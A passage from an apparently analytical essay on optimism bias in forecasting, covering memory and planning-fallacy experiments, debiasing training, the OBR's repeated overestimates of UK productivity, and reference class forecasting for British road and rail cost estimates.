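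Something similar could happen in an office without anyone intending it. If staff keep retelling the forecast that came true, at conferences and to new recruits, but mention the failures only once in a report, they will later remember their record as better than it was. Conlon's model implies that this distortion grows with time, because people have had more chances to repeat the pleasant parts of the distant past.

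How people respond to correction should depend on which explanation is right. People who misremember because they want to will dislike a correction and may try to forget it again, whereas people misled by repetition have no reason to resist it. An organisation could help the second group by discussing its failures as often as its successes. Zimmermann's finding about payment does not show which explanation is right because, as Conlon points out, people who know their memories are imperfect will try harder to remember when they are paid for accuracy, whether or not they had been deceiving themselves.

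An experiment in *Investor Memory* (2021) suggests that motive plays some role. People who had chosen their own investments remembered too many good outcomes and too few bad ones, while those who held investments they had not chosen, or who only watched, did not. Repetition could also explain this if people brood more on their own choices. Either way, someone who had no part in the original decision will probably remember its results more accurately. Motive may also combine with other causes. Maier and Quint (2025) found in the laboratory that the wish to remember good news and the tendency to remember whatever resembles the present reinforced each other, particularly when people put little effort into remembering.

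### Explaining away past lateness

Remembering past delays accurately does not help forecasters who consider them irrelevant. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied people's predictions of when they would finish academic and everyday tasks. In one study, students expected to complete their theses in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students knew that they had finished earlier work late, but they tended to blame temporary events outside their control. For example, a student might blame a broken computer for a late essay and expect to finish the next one on time because the computer now works. The explanation may be true, but it is a mistake to assume that nothing else will delay the next essay.

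Buehler and colleagues also found that asking people to recall how long similar tasks had taken did little to make their predictions more realistic. Predictions lost most of their optimism only when participants also had to describe how the current task would go if it resembled the earlier ones. An organisation that just attaches a table of old overruns to each new proposal may therefore see little improvement. It would do better to make the proposer start from the old overruns and justify any departure from them, which is close to what reference class forecasting requires.

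People underestimated their own completion times but not those of others. This fits the finding that people who only observe an investment remember it without bias, and it suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask a colleague to make the estimate. The colleague needs to share neither the proposer's hopes nor their workload, which is easier for a student's acquaintance than for a subordinate.

Rewards can reduce or worsen the bias, depending on what the organisation rewards. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* compares its theory with earlier experiments and concludes that paying for accurate predictions reduces the fallacy, whereas paying for early completion makes it worse. A department that gives managers a bonus for fast delivery may therefore encourage them to believe in unrealistic schedules.

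### Short courses against bias

Early attempts to train people out of biases had little success, and many researchers turned to changing incentives or how organisations present decisions. More recent training trials have had better results. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a computer game and an instructional video on biases that matter in intelligence analysis. One experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for one's existing beliefs), the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character instead of their situation, and the belief that one is less biased than others. A second covered three further biases, including anchoring, in which an arbitrary starting number pulls an estimate towards it.

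The game reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% at both times. The game gave players practice and personal feedback, which may explain its larger effect. Two months is a long follow-up for this research, but short compared with the life of a railway project. The tests used problems like those in the training, and participants knew they were being tested. Neither experiment measured whether people became less optimistic about their own plans.

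In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single session of training against confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the training. Because of the timetable, some did the case before the training and others after it. Those already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option, which agreed with the hypothesis the case first suggested. The result shows that training can carry over to a problem that does not remind people of it. It is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since the timetable determined who had trained before doing the case. The students also had no contract or promotion to lose by opposing the launch.

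Unlike those two studies, *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested forecasts of real events, using four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Some volunteers took a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past cases and to review their earlier forecasts. Their Brier scores were between 6% and 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18.

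The gain per forecast was small, but it was remarkable for an hour of training, and it appeared in every year of the tournament. A better Brier score doesn't show which fault the training corrected, because forecasters can improve by removing a bias in one direction, by making less extreme forecasts, or by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The volunteers also worked in unusually favourable conditions, with questions that closed within months, definite answers and a scoring rule that rewarded honesty.

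National security officials do not necessarily start out better at judging probabilities than the volunteers. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from about 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials gave the probability that various statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90%, fewer than 60% of the statements were true. If exactly 60% of those statements had been true, an official who said 90% each time would have averaged a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by always saying 50%.

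Friedman found that about two minutes of training made the officials' judgements better calibrated. An error that can be reduced so quickly is unlikely to be deliberate, and more likely persisted because nobody had shown the officials their record. But the officials were trained just before the test, a setting as favourable as looking up one's returns just before predicting them, so the improvement is weak evidence of what they would write in a briefing six months later.

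### Reviewing one's own errors

Many organisations meet after each project to discuss what went wrong, believing this will improve the next estimate. Jørgensen and Gruschke tested this belief in *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions on Effort Estimation and Uncertainty Assessments* (2009). They randomly assigned 20 software professionals to two groups, and everyone estimated and then completed the same five programming tasks. After each task, one group spent at least half an hour analysing how its estimates and stated uncertainty had compared with the result, while the other group went straight to the next task.

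The sessions did not make the estimates more accurate or the uncertainty assessments more realistic. With ten people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations, so it may have missed a modest benefit. Five tasks also gave the participants little to learn from. Still, the participants had advantages that a ministry lacks. They did the work themselves, learned the outcome within hours or days and had time set aside to think about it.

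In a follow-up with 83 software professionals, Jørgensen and Gruschke varied whose errors people saw. Those who received feedback on other people's estimates later assessed uncertainty more realistically than those who received the same feedback on their own. People apparently look for an explanation when they see their own miss, but not when they see someone else's. Explanations like those Buehler's students gave make a miss seem unlikely to recur.

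The investors who looked up their returns did benefit from their own record, which seems to contradict this, but their task was different. They copied down a figure and made a prediction at once, whereas the software professionals spent half an hour interpreting what had happened. If the difference between the experiments is real, discussion may do harm by giving people time to find excuses. An organisation could test this cheaply by giving some teams the bare figures from earlier projects and others a full review, then comparing their next estimates, though it would need many more than twenty people.

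### Pressures missing from the experiments

Most of these researchers removed the pressures under which officials make forecasts. Huffman and colleagues promised the store managers secrecy so that nobody would exaggerate to impress the firm, and the tournament volunteers had no minister to please. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people hold biased beliefs even when they gain little by stating them, but almost no evidence on whether a trained forecaster will keep to a higher cost estimate after a superior asks for a lower one. Training cannot stop strategic misrepresentation, and might even help a skilled official make a distorted forecast more plausible.

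Nearly all of these experiments also measured individuals, although several people usually work on an official forecast. Suppose an analyst learns to add 30% to every first estimate, and an untrained reviewer, seeing a higher number than usual, takes the 30% off. The published forecast is then unchanged, even though the training worked on the analyst. To detect this, an experimenter would have to train some whole teams and not others, then score the forecasts the teams published.

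The trials of single-session training followed participants for a few months at most, so they do not show whether the effects last longer. Staff turnover is also a problem. About 6% of the chain's managers left the job each quarter. At that rate, an office would lose 39% of the staff it trained today within two years, even if everyone who stayed remembered the training.

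## Records of official economic forecasts

Official economic forecasters work under the pressures that most of the experiments left out, and anyone can check their forecasts against later statistics. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel examined forecasts from 33 countries. On average, the agencies expected faster growth and healthier budgets than their countries achieved. They were more optimistic in booms, and more optimistic about the budget three years ahead than about next year's. Eurozone governments, which had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, showed more bias than the others. For a minister who has promised to stay within such a limit, forecasting more revenue is easier than cutting spending.

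Chile's official forecasts, by contrast, were not too optimistic even in booms. Its ministers took important assumptions, such as the long-run price of copper, from panels of outside experts. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found less bias in eurozone countries where an independent body supplied the budget forecasts. But governments that volunteer for outside scrutiny may already forecast more carefully, so the comparison cannot show how much the independent bodies reduced bias.

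Economists call such bodies fiscal councils. Robert Chote, the first chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), told MPs that about 55 now exist (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Only 18 of them prepare forecasts, and only two countries require the government to use those forecasts. Most councils check whether the government is keeping to its fiscal rules. A council may do good without forecasting well. In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) point to evidence that having one lowers a government's borrowing costs, but lenders may value the council's openness more than its accuracy.

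### The OBR's errors by horizon

The British government created the OBR in 2010 so that ministers would no longer control the official forecast. Chote told the committee that the Treasury's earlier deficit forecasts had repeatedly been too optimistic, mainly because of hard-to-justify assumptions about corporation tax from banks and other financial firms. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) lists finding persistent bias as one purpose of doing so. If independence and compulsory self-evaluation were enough to remove a bias, the OBR's forecasts should not have one.

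The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2025) reviewed fifteen years of forecasts, and the financial news service MNI published its main figures. On average, the OBR underestimated annual GDP growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points, but overestimated it by 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.7 points five years ahead. Because these errors partly cancel out, they average to an overestimate of only 0.2 points, which might make the OBR's forecasts seem nearly unbiased.

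The five-year figure rests on less evidence than it seems to. The OBR had made 27 forecasts in 13 years when it first reviewed its whole record in 2023, but 13 years contain only two complete, non-overlapping five-year periods. Many of the forecasts also covered the same shocks, the pandemic and the energy crisis. The growth figures alone therefore do not prove that the OBR's method was at fault. The productivity forecasts are stronger evidence, because the OBR made a specific assumption about the long-run trend and had to keep lowering that assumption.

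### Fifteen years of lower productivity forecasts

Productivity is economic output per hour worked. It largely determines how fast wages and tax revenue can grow, so a small change in its expected growth can force a chancellor to rewrite a budget. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), British productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024. Five years of growth at 2.1% leaves productivity almost 8% higher than five years at 0.6%.

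The OBR at first expected productivity growth to return to about 2.2%. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, said the OBR repeatedly forecast a pick-up while output per hour stayed flat. The OBR lowered its trend forecast in March 2016 because the stagnation had lasted so long, and again that November because it expected Brexit to hold productivity back. Outsiders still thought the forecast was too optimistic. *Productivity growth*, an article in the magazine Prospect, asked whether a recovery to 1.8% by 2020 was realistic when growth had averaged less than 0.5% over the previous five years.

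In October 2017 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) conceded that average productivity growth over the past five years, 0.2%, was a better guide to that year than the 1.6% it had forecast in March. The following month it made its largest cut to forecast productivity growth, 0.5 points by its own account. Christensen and Thwaites (2025), in *Trend setters*, put the cut at 0.6 points by comparing the final year of successive forecasts. The OBR cut its forecast by a further 0.1 points in March 2020.

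By then the OBR was assuming that the economy's underlying efficiency would eventually improve at a rate halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis, which implied productivity growth of about 1.3% a year. It kept this assumption for eight years, with small adjustments. In March 2025 the OBR wrote that successive forecasts of trend productivity had "proven to be too optimistic", but it kept the assumption at 1¼% in the same document. It cut the figure to 1.0% in November.

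The OBR kept this bias for a long time after acknowledging it, but did not ignore it. It changed its forecast several times in the right direction, but each change was too small. An organisation that uses its record only to decide whether to lower the forecast will usually lower it after a run of bad years. It also needs to check whether its previous corrections were large enough, which would have led the OBR to distrust the halfway rule sooner.

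The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published with the November forecast, explains its new reasoning. The OBR had earlier attributed much of the weakness in productivity to the pandemic and the energy crisis, and expected a rebound as those faded. By 2025 it gave more weight to lasting causes, such as weaker trade and the movement of workers into health and social care, where productivity is lower. It still expected productivity growth to rise from 0.7% in 2025, partly because artificial intelligence would add 0.2 percentage points a year by the end of the forecast. Its pessimistic scenario assumed growth of about 0.5% a year, roughly Britain's average since the financial crisis.

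### What the yearly evaluations found

The OBR's own *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) described a tendency to overestimate growth and underestimate government borrowing. OBR economists also compared themselves with other forecasters and with the Treasury over the previous twenty years. A lack of records therefore cannot explain why the bias persisted.

The yearly reports are less suited than the long reviews to finding a slow-moving error. In its 2026 report, the OBR judged three forecasts for a single financial year, 2024–25, made one, two and roughly five years ahead. It attributed most of the economic misses to the 2022 energy price shock. That is probably correct, but every year has some event that makes it unusual. A forecaster can explain each miss accurately and still overlook that nearly all of them were in the same direction, as Buehler's students did with their late essays.

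The OBR also has to choose which forecast to judge. Its official forecast of March 2020 predated the first lockdown, so for the five-year comparison it instead evaluated a scenario it had published in July 2020. That choice makes sense for studying how well the OBR understood the pandemic, but it is less suitable for measuring bias, because an organisation that excludes forecasts made obsolete by a disaster will remove some of its most optimistic ones from the record.

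### A method that expects the old trend to return

The most direct explanation of the bias is that the OBR's method pulled its forecasts back towards the past. *The Missing Link*, a note from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), attributes the errors largely to the OBR expecting growth to return to its average rate without analysing why productivity had changed. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) shows how this happens in a simplified version of the kind of model the OBR uses.

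Suppose growth has a long-run average μ, and each year a fraction ρ of any departure from it carries over to the next. Standing at growth x, the model forecasts growth h years ahead as

μ + ρʰ(x − μ).

This works well while μ stays the same. If a financial crisis lowers the true average from μ to m and nobody updates the model, the average signed error is (m − μ)(1 − ρʰ) once growth has settled around m. With the British averages of 2.1% and 0.6%, and ρ at one half, the model overpredicts growth by 0.75 points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.45 points five years ahead. The error approaches the full 1.5-point fall in the average as the horizon lengthens. It recurs the next year because the forecast again starts from low growth and rises toward the old average.

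The OBR's forecasts also err more towards optimism at longer horizons, as this account predicts, but the account does not explain why its one-year-ahead forecasts were too pessimistic. Revisions to the statistics may be part of the reason. According to the OBR's *Productivity* pages, the OECD found that early estimates of British GDP growth tended to be revised upwards, which would make forecasts based on them look too low.

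Economists at the OBR also adjust their model by hand, so they could have overruled it. Chote told MPs that there was "a limited amount of science" behind such forecasts, and that he and his colleagues had to decide how much weight to give the recent weak years against the decades of stronger growth before them. The halfway rule was one way to set those weights, but it became less reasonable over time. In 2019 it weighted every year equally, because there were ten years of data on each side of the crisis. Five more years averaging 0.4% would have lowered the equally weighted average for output per hour to about 1.2%. By keeping the midpoint, the OBR gave each year before the crisis more weight than each year after it. The 1.0% it adopted in 2025 gives the earlier period a weight of a little over a quarter.

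### A forecast that adapts after a break

Castle and colleagues compared the OBR's forecasts with a simple method they call a smooth random walk, which projects forward the average growth of the latest two years. In the example above, this method would start to lower its forecast as soon as growth fell, and within two years it would forecast 0.6% rather than a return to 2.1%.

For forecasts made from 2010 until just before the pandemic, the alternative was substantially more accurate than the OBR at horizons beyond about five quarters. When Castle and colleagues extended the comparison to 2025, the two were about equally accurate up to ten quarters ahead, but beyond that the OBR was less accurate by a growing margin. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which counts scatter as well as bias, so any extra scatter in the alternative added less error than the OBR's bias towards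 the old trend.

The choice of series favours the alternative method. British productivity after 2008 had one large break followed by a long stagnation, and a method that gives little weight to older data will do very well on such a series. It would do badly after a deep but temporary recession. If growth averaged −1% for two years and then recovered to 2%, the alternative would forecast five more years of decline, while the OBR's method would be nearly right. Castle and colleagues chose their method knowing about the stagnation, although Hendry had published an earlier version in 2006, before the crisis. They also cite better results from a related method on British inflation between 2020 and 2024, when several shocks came in succession.

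A forecast that adapts quickly to new data is also affected more by errors in that data. Christensen and Thwaites note that official figures showed productivity falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025, because the survey behind them had overstated employment growth. Their own estimate, based largely on tax records, was a rise of 1.6%. A forecaster relying on the latest two years would have reached very different conclusions depending on which source they used. Christensen and Thwaites calculate that changing trend growth by 0.2 points moves the public finances by about £14 billion by the fourth year. A chancellor might therefore have to raise taxes because of a faulty survey and lower them after the correction.

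The OBR could have benefited from the alternative without adopting it. Castle and colleagues recommend running it beside the official model, so that forecasters ask why they still expect a recovery when the two persistently differ. The difference would not show whether the trend had changed, but forecasters would have to state what evidence would persuade them that it had, and the OBR had published no such criterion.

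### Agreement with other forecasters

Most other forecasters made the same mistake. According to MNI, outside forecasters overestimated growth five years ahead by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the OBR, and were slightly more pessimistic than the OBR about the year ahead. Productivity also fell short of forecasts in the United States and other rich countries.

This partly defends the OBR, since the outsiders faced the same pandemic and energy crisis, but it is much weaker as evidence that the OBR's method was sound. Chote told the committee that all these forecasters worked from essentially the same public information. If twenty of them assume that growth will return to its pre-2008 average, their agreement is not further evidence that it will. Some may also have stayed near the consensus to protect their reputations, as in the model of shaded forecasts described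 earlier.

A wish to match other forecasters cannot explain the last part of the OBR's delay in cutting its forecast, because by then its forecast was higher than theirs. In March 2025 it expected the economy's capacity to grow by 1.79% a year in the medium term. The BBC's *Why does lower productivity mean tax rises are more likely?* gives the Bank of England's figure as 1.5% and the International Monetary Fund's as 1.36%. Comparison with other forecasts seems to have helped correct the OBR's, as its economists noted in November that the new forecast was closer to the others. It was still at the top of the range of outside forecasts.

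### The political cost of a downgrade

A lower productivity forecast can be very unpleasant for a government. The OBR's November 2025 cut would by itself have reduced revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had left herself a margin of only £9.9 billion against her rule on borrowing for day-to-day spending. A former Labour adviser told The Guardian that she had every right to be livid. If the OBR's leaders foresaw such reactions, they had a reason to wait for another year of data.

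The record gives this explanation only modest support. Outside forecasters had no chancellor to consider, yet their growth forecasts were about as optimistic. The OBR also cut its productivity forecast at one of the most painful times it could have chosen. Earlier chancellors had usually kept a larger margin, so a body trying to avoid trouble would have made the cut while they could absorb the loss. Neither point rules out pressure in a particular year, and outsiders cannot observe what the OBR's leaders chose not to do.

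Forecasters who are simply reluctant to revise could cause the same delay without any fear of ministers. Productivity figures are so erratic that changing the trend after each release would make the forecast useless for planning. The OBR therefore had good reason to wait, but a body that waits until the case is overwhelming will keep erring in the same direction until then. It may then make one large correction, which a Treasury source predicted before the 2025 budget, telling The Guardian that the OBR would probably "kitchen sink it".

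Christensen and Thwaites suggest that the OBR should review the assumption every year and publish its conclusion before detailed forecasting begins. The OBR would then have to justify leaving the assumption unchanged, and the fixed timetable would make it harder for critics to accuse it of timing a change to embarrass the government. An annual review would help less if the OBR kept returning to the halfway rule.

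### Biases built into the OBR's task

Parliament asks the OBR to forecast what will happen under the government's stated policies, even if the OBR doubts that ministers will carry them out. The clearest case is fuel duty, which governments say every year they will raise with inflation and then do not. The OBR still has to include the increase in its central forecast, so everyone involved knows that the forecast overstates fuel duty revenue. Richard Hughes, who followed Chote as chair, told the Treasury Committee that the OBR responded by also publishing what would happen if the increase never came.

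Public spending causes a larger error of the same kind. Governments plan tight budgets for the later years of a forecast and relax them as those years approach. Hughes said that in recent years departmental spending explained all of the OBR's error in forecasting borrowing four and five years ahead, with its other errors roughly cancelling out. Chote called the underprediction of borrowing "a feature and not a bug". He thought an unelected body would be drawn into politics if it predicted how future ministers would break their promises. Hughes preferred to let the OBR replace implausible spending plans with its own estimate, a power it has since gained. Hughes has the better case on accuracy, but Chote is right that the OBR should not be blamed for following its instructions.

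The central forecast also assumes that no new shock will occur, good or bad. If bad surprises are more common or more severe than good ones, the forecast will be too optimistic on average even if every other assumption is correct. Suppose each year has a one-in-ten chance of a shock that permanently removes 3% of GDP, and there is no comparable chance of good news. A forecast without shocks will then be about 1.5% too high after five years on average, although it will be exactly right in most five-year periods. The OBR publishes scenarios and ranges to show such risks, but chancellors set taxes using the central forecast.

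Ministers can also influence an independent forecaster through the information they supply. Before each budget, the Treasury sent the OBR papers on how proposed measures would help the economy. Chote recalled that in ten years it never sent one about a past policy that was working less well than expected. Even if the OBR judged every paper fairly, it would still hear mostly about policies that might raise growth. The OBR eventually limited the effect by counting only measures expected to change the economy's capacity by at least 0.1%, which reduced the number it had to allow for from 19 to six.

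### How far the record counts against the OBR

Hughes said that the OBR's forecasts for the first three years ahead were more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's had been, but that its forecasts for the fourth and fifth years were less accurate. He blamed the weaker later forecasts on overestimated productivity, unrealistic spending plans and a much rougher period for the economy. He recalled that as a Treasury official in the 2000s he could safely expect growth of 2.5% to 2.75% every year. HM Treasury told Parliament that the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing had typically been more accurate than its own. This record fits the view that independence removes optimism meant to please a minister, such as the old assumptions about bank taxes, but does little to correct a mistaken belief that independent economists share.

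Expecting a return to trend was also reasonable at first. Growth had been close to 2% for decades, and earlier slumps had ended in recoveries. Suppose annual productivity growth normally varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Four independent years averaging 0.6% would then be two standard errors below 2.1%, enough to make a forecaster doubt the old trend. But years within one slump are not independent, so a careful forecaster would have needed several more. By that standard, the cuts of 2016 and 2017 came somewhat late, and the optimism that remained after 2017 is harder to excuse. Some economists, however, thought the OBR risked overcorrecting in 2025. Analysts quoted in City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* pointed to tax data showing productivity growth of 2.1% over the latest year.

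The Office for National Statistics has since revised the productivity data used to judge the OBR's forecasts. Van Reenen (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that it now estimates productivity per hour has grown twice as fast since the financial crisis as it previously thought, though still only about half as fast as before the crisis. If the pre-crisis average remains near 2.1%, growth since the crisis has been about 1%. The OBR's original forecast of 2.2% would still be far too high. But the 1.3% it held until 2025 would be only slightly optimistic, and the 1.0% it adopted in November 2025, partly because of weak official data, would be close to the post-crisis average. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) discusses the recent revisions. Castle and colleagues used the earlier data, so repeating their comparison with the new figures would show how much of the OBR's apparent bias after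 2017 came from its method and how much from the data.

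## Cost estimates before and after corrective rules

The OBR lowered its productivity forecast several times but had no rule for how large the corrections should be. British officials who estimate the cost of roads and railways have had such a rule since 2003, when HM Treasury's *Green Book* first included an explicit procedure for correcting optimism. Comparing their estimates with final costs can show whether a compulsory correction works better than a warning.

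### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. It corrects an estimate using the distribution of past errors in similar projects. Flyvbjerg set out the steps for British transport planners in 2004.

The planner starts by choosing a class of past projects that is broad enough for reliable statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one. Flyvbjerg thought ten projects were normally the minimum. His class for roads had 172, of which 128 were British. For each project, the planner calculates how far the final cost exceeded the estimate at the decision to build, after removing inflation. Sorting these overruns from lowest to highest gives a curve showing what share of projects stayed within any given overrun. Among the roads, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.

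Whoever is paying then chooses an acceptable chance of going over budget, and the curve gives the percentage to add. Suppose a new motorway has an estimate of £100 million and the client will accept a 20% chance of an overrun. The budget must then be large enough that 80% of past roads would have fitted inside it, so the planner adds 32% and asks for £132 million. The budget for the same £100 million estimate depends on the client's caution and the type of project:

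| Acceptable chance of overrun | Road | Railway | Bridge or tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £115m | £140m | £123m |
| 20% | £132m | £157m | £155m |
| 10% | £145m | £168m | £183m |

(The guidance slipped in one of its own examples. It gave a £300 million metro a budget of £504 million at a 20% risk, when the correct figure is £471 million.)

The planner does not have to predict what will go wrong on this motorway, because the reference class already includes roads that cost more because of archaeological finds or bad weather. The class consists of approved projects, so their overruns also include any underestimation caused by the optimizer's curse.

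The planner still has to judge whether the new project is typical of its class, and Flyvbjerg warned that optimism could return at this point. A team that has analysed its risks unusually well may deserve a smaller addition to its cost estimate, but many teams will believe they have done so.

### The British rules

In 2003 HM Treasury introduced a correction that gave two percentages for each type of project. The upper was the average overrun among past projects in Mott MacDonald's study, and the lower was a target for a well-managed project by the time it signed a contract. For an ordinary new road these were 44% and 3%, and for equipment and software projects they were 200% and 10%. Appraisers had to start from the upper percentage and could reduce it as they dealt with known causes of overruns.

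In HM Treasury's example, a specialist hospital is estimated to cost £100 million, and adding the upper percentage of 51% raises the estimate to £151 million. The appraisers then report that they have dealt fully with four causes of past overruns, including poor contractors and difficult sites, and partly with a fifth, an inadequate business case. Under the guidance, this removes about 24% of the bias, so the addition falls from 51% to 39%. The precautions cost £0.89 million and lower the estimate by about £12 million. HM Treasury wanted tangible evidence and independent verification before any such reduction. But proving that a team has hired good contractors does not show whether good contractors reduce overruns, or by how much.

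Flyvbjerg's rule was stricter. In general, planners could reduce the addition to a cost estimate only when audits of finished projects showed that overruns had fallen. He reported that overruns had stayed high for 70 years.

The Department for Transport later commissioned a much larger study of rail cost estimates. *Optimism Bias Study* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2016) compared estimates with final costs for 2,050 projects at Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure. Most were small, with a median cost of about £509,000. The estimates already included allowances for risk, and final costs exceeded them by only 7% on average. For estimates made at the earliest stage, the average overrun was 3%, and 78% of projects cost no more than the estimate.

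Of those projects, 26% cost exactly as much as the early estimate, so the rule may have been less successful than it looks. Costs that varied naturally around a forecast would almost never match it exactly. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that managers had spent the whole allowance because it was in their budgets, though some may instead have cut back a project to stay within its budget. Staff also entered the data by hand and made many mistakes, so some of the matches may be errors.

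The matches also cast doubt on the study's main recommendation, which was to add 64% to the earliest estimates. Network Rail had not recorded its allowances separately, so De Reyck and colleagues assumed that staff had followed the company's guideline of adding 60% at the first stage. A 3% overrun on top of that gives 1.6 × 1.03, or about 1.65. Most of the recommended 64% is therefore the allowance that Network Rail was already supposed to be adding. If managers spend whatever allowance they receive, researchers will conclude in each new study that they needed it. The 64% is close to the 66% from Mott MacDonald's work in 2002, but this does not show that estimators' uncorrected figures were still as optimistic as before.

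The study provides little evidence on the worst outcomes. It excluded projects whose costs had risen by more than 500% or fallen by more than half, on the grounds that the data were probably wrong or the project had changed. The Department for Transport noted that the study also left out a group of upgrades still under way, because they had no final cost, and advised appraisers of similarly large or complicated projects to look for better evidence.

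In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), Flyvbjerg's consulting firm, Oxford Global Projects, replaced the 2004 curves with larger ones based on 977 roads and 355 railways from around the world. Measured against the estimate at the final decision to build, the median overrun for a new railway was 19%, but the average was 30% because a few railways had very large overruns. A department that added 19% to each of ten £100 million railways would budget £1.19 billion and spend £1.3 billion on average. For this reason, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, advised the Department for Transport to set contingencies by the average. Even 30% may be too low, since the firm dropped the most extreme 5% of projects at each end before averaging.

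Oxford Global Projects also reported that the median overrun was the same whether planners made the estimate at an early outline stage or at the final decision. Only the worst overruns shrank as planning advanced. The firm thought planners might be anchored to their first figures. But the addition needed for an 80% chance of staying within budget is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the earliest stage than at the final decision for railways, roads, buildings, and bridges and tunnels alike. Separate evidence on four kinds of project would be unlikely to give exactly the same difference, so the firm probably applied a common adjustment to all of them. If so, the unchanging median may come from that adjustment. The reviewers also had doubts, because they expected the median to change between stages based on Network Rail's data.

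More importantly, the reviewers asked for a comparison of such curves' predictions with actual project costs since 2004. The update did not include one, although the department had adopted the method sixteen years earlier. The reviewers also asked for tests of the curves on projects that had not been used to draw them, and for any trend over time. They could not repeat the calculations because the data were confidential.

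Better evidence that the method predicts costs comes from a study of 420 buildings in Turkey, described by Oxford Global Projects. Researchers drew the curve from three quarters of the projects and used it to forecast the costs of the rest. The corrected forecasts were more accurate than conventional ones. This shows that past overruns help predict future ones, but it doesn't show how promoters will behave once they know the correction may decide whether their project goes ahead.

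### English roads after the reforms

The most encouraging evidence on overruns comes from Chapman (2024). *Project delivery performance* examined all 138 major road schemes completed in England from 2001 to 2016, using public data, so nobody could have picked out the failures or the successes. Among the 134 schemes with cost figures, the median overrun was 2.4%. The median fell from 11% for roads completed by 2008 to −6% for those completed later, so the typical later road cost less than forecast. The average overrun was higher, at 10.4% overall, because a few schemes had very large overruns. But most of the largest schemes came in under budget, and the programme as a whole cost slightly less than forecast.

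Oxford Global Projects gives a median overrun of 18% for British roads, which seems to contradict this. Much of the gap may come from using different baselines. The firm measures from a basic estimate with all contingency removed, whereas Chapman measures from the forecast at the final decision to invest, which probably included some allowance for risk. If a road has a basic estimate of £100 million, is approved at £115 million and costs £118 million, its overrun is 18% on the first measure and 2.6% on the second. The two samples also cover different roads and years. Both results could be right if estimators remained optimistic and the allowance for risk made up for it.

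Roads on which construction began by 2007 cost an average of 18.2% more than estimated, while the 38 that began later cost an average of 10.7% less. Chapman doubted that HM Treasury's rules had directly caused this improvement and credited reforms at the Highways Agency, which was responsible for building the roads. A parliamentary committee had attributed 45% of the variation in costs to construction inflation. Between 2005 and 2007, the agency and the Department for Transport revised their inflation assumptions, involved contractors earlier and required a new appraisal whenever a scheme needed more money.

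A recession began at almost the same time as the improvement and probably lowered contractors' prices, which would have produced underruns even without better forecasts. Chapman mentions the financial crisis but finds it difficult to say whether it mattered. The later group also includes only roads that started after 2007 and opened by 2016, so it omits any with very long delays. These objections make the cause uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that overruns fell.

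An average of −10.7% is also a forecasting error. It is more than four standard errors from zero, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the roads' costs were independent, though one recession could have lowered them all. Overestimates also do harm, because money set aside for one road cannot pay for another. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries argued in TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) that very large allowances distort comparisons between projects. This will happen if the allowances exceed the true bias for some kinds of project but not others.

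Forecasts of what the roads would achieve did not improve. Planners summarise a road's value by dividing its benefits by its costs. The median ratio fell from 4.2 in forecasts to 3.0 after opening for the earlier roads, and from 4.6 to 2.7 for the later ones. The later roads tended to cost less than expected, which alone would have raised the ratio, so their benefits probably fell well short of the forecasts. Chapman nevertheless found no evidence of systematic bias in planning, partly because nearly all the roads were worth more than they cost, but a road can meet that standard and still deliver much less than planners forecast.

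HM Treasury's 2003 guidance supplied percentages for correcting capital costs but none for benefits. Cost forecasts then improved and benefit forecasts did not, which is some evidence that the rule helped. The evidence is weaker because the shortfall in benefits is disputed. Oxford Global Projects measured the benefits of British roads by counting traffic, and found them only 1% below forecast on average. Planners may have predicted the number of drivers well but overestimated how much each would gain. Chapman's ratio after opening is also partly a forecast, because it includes a new estimate of benefits over the rest of the road's life.

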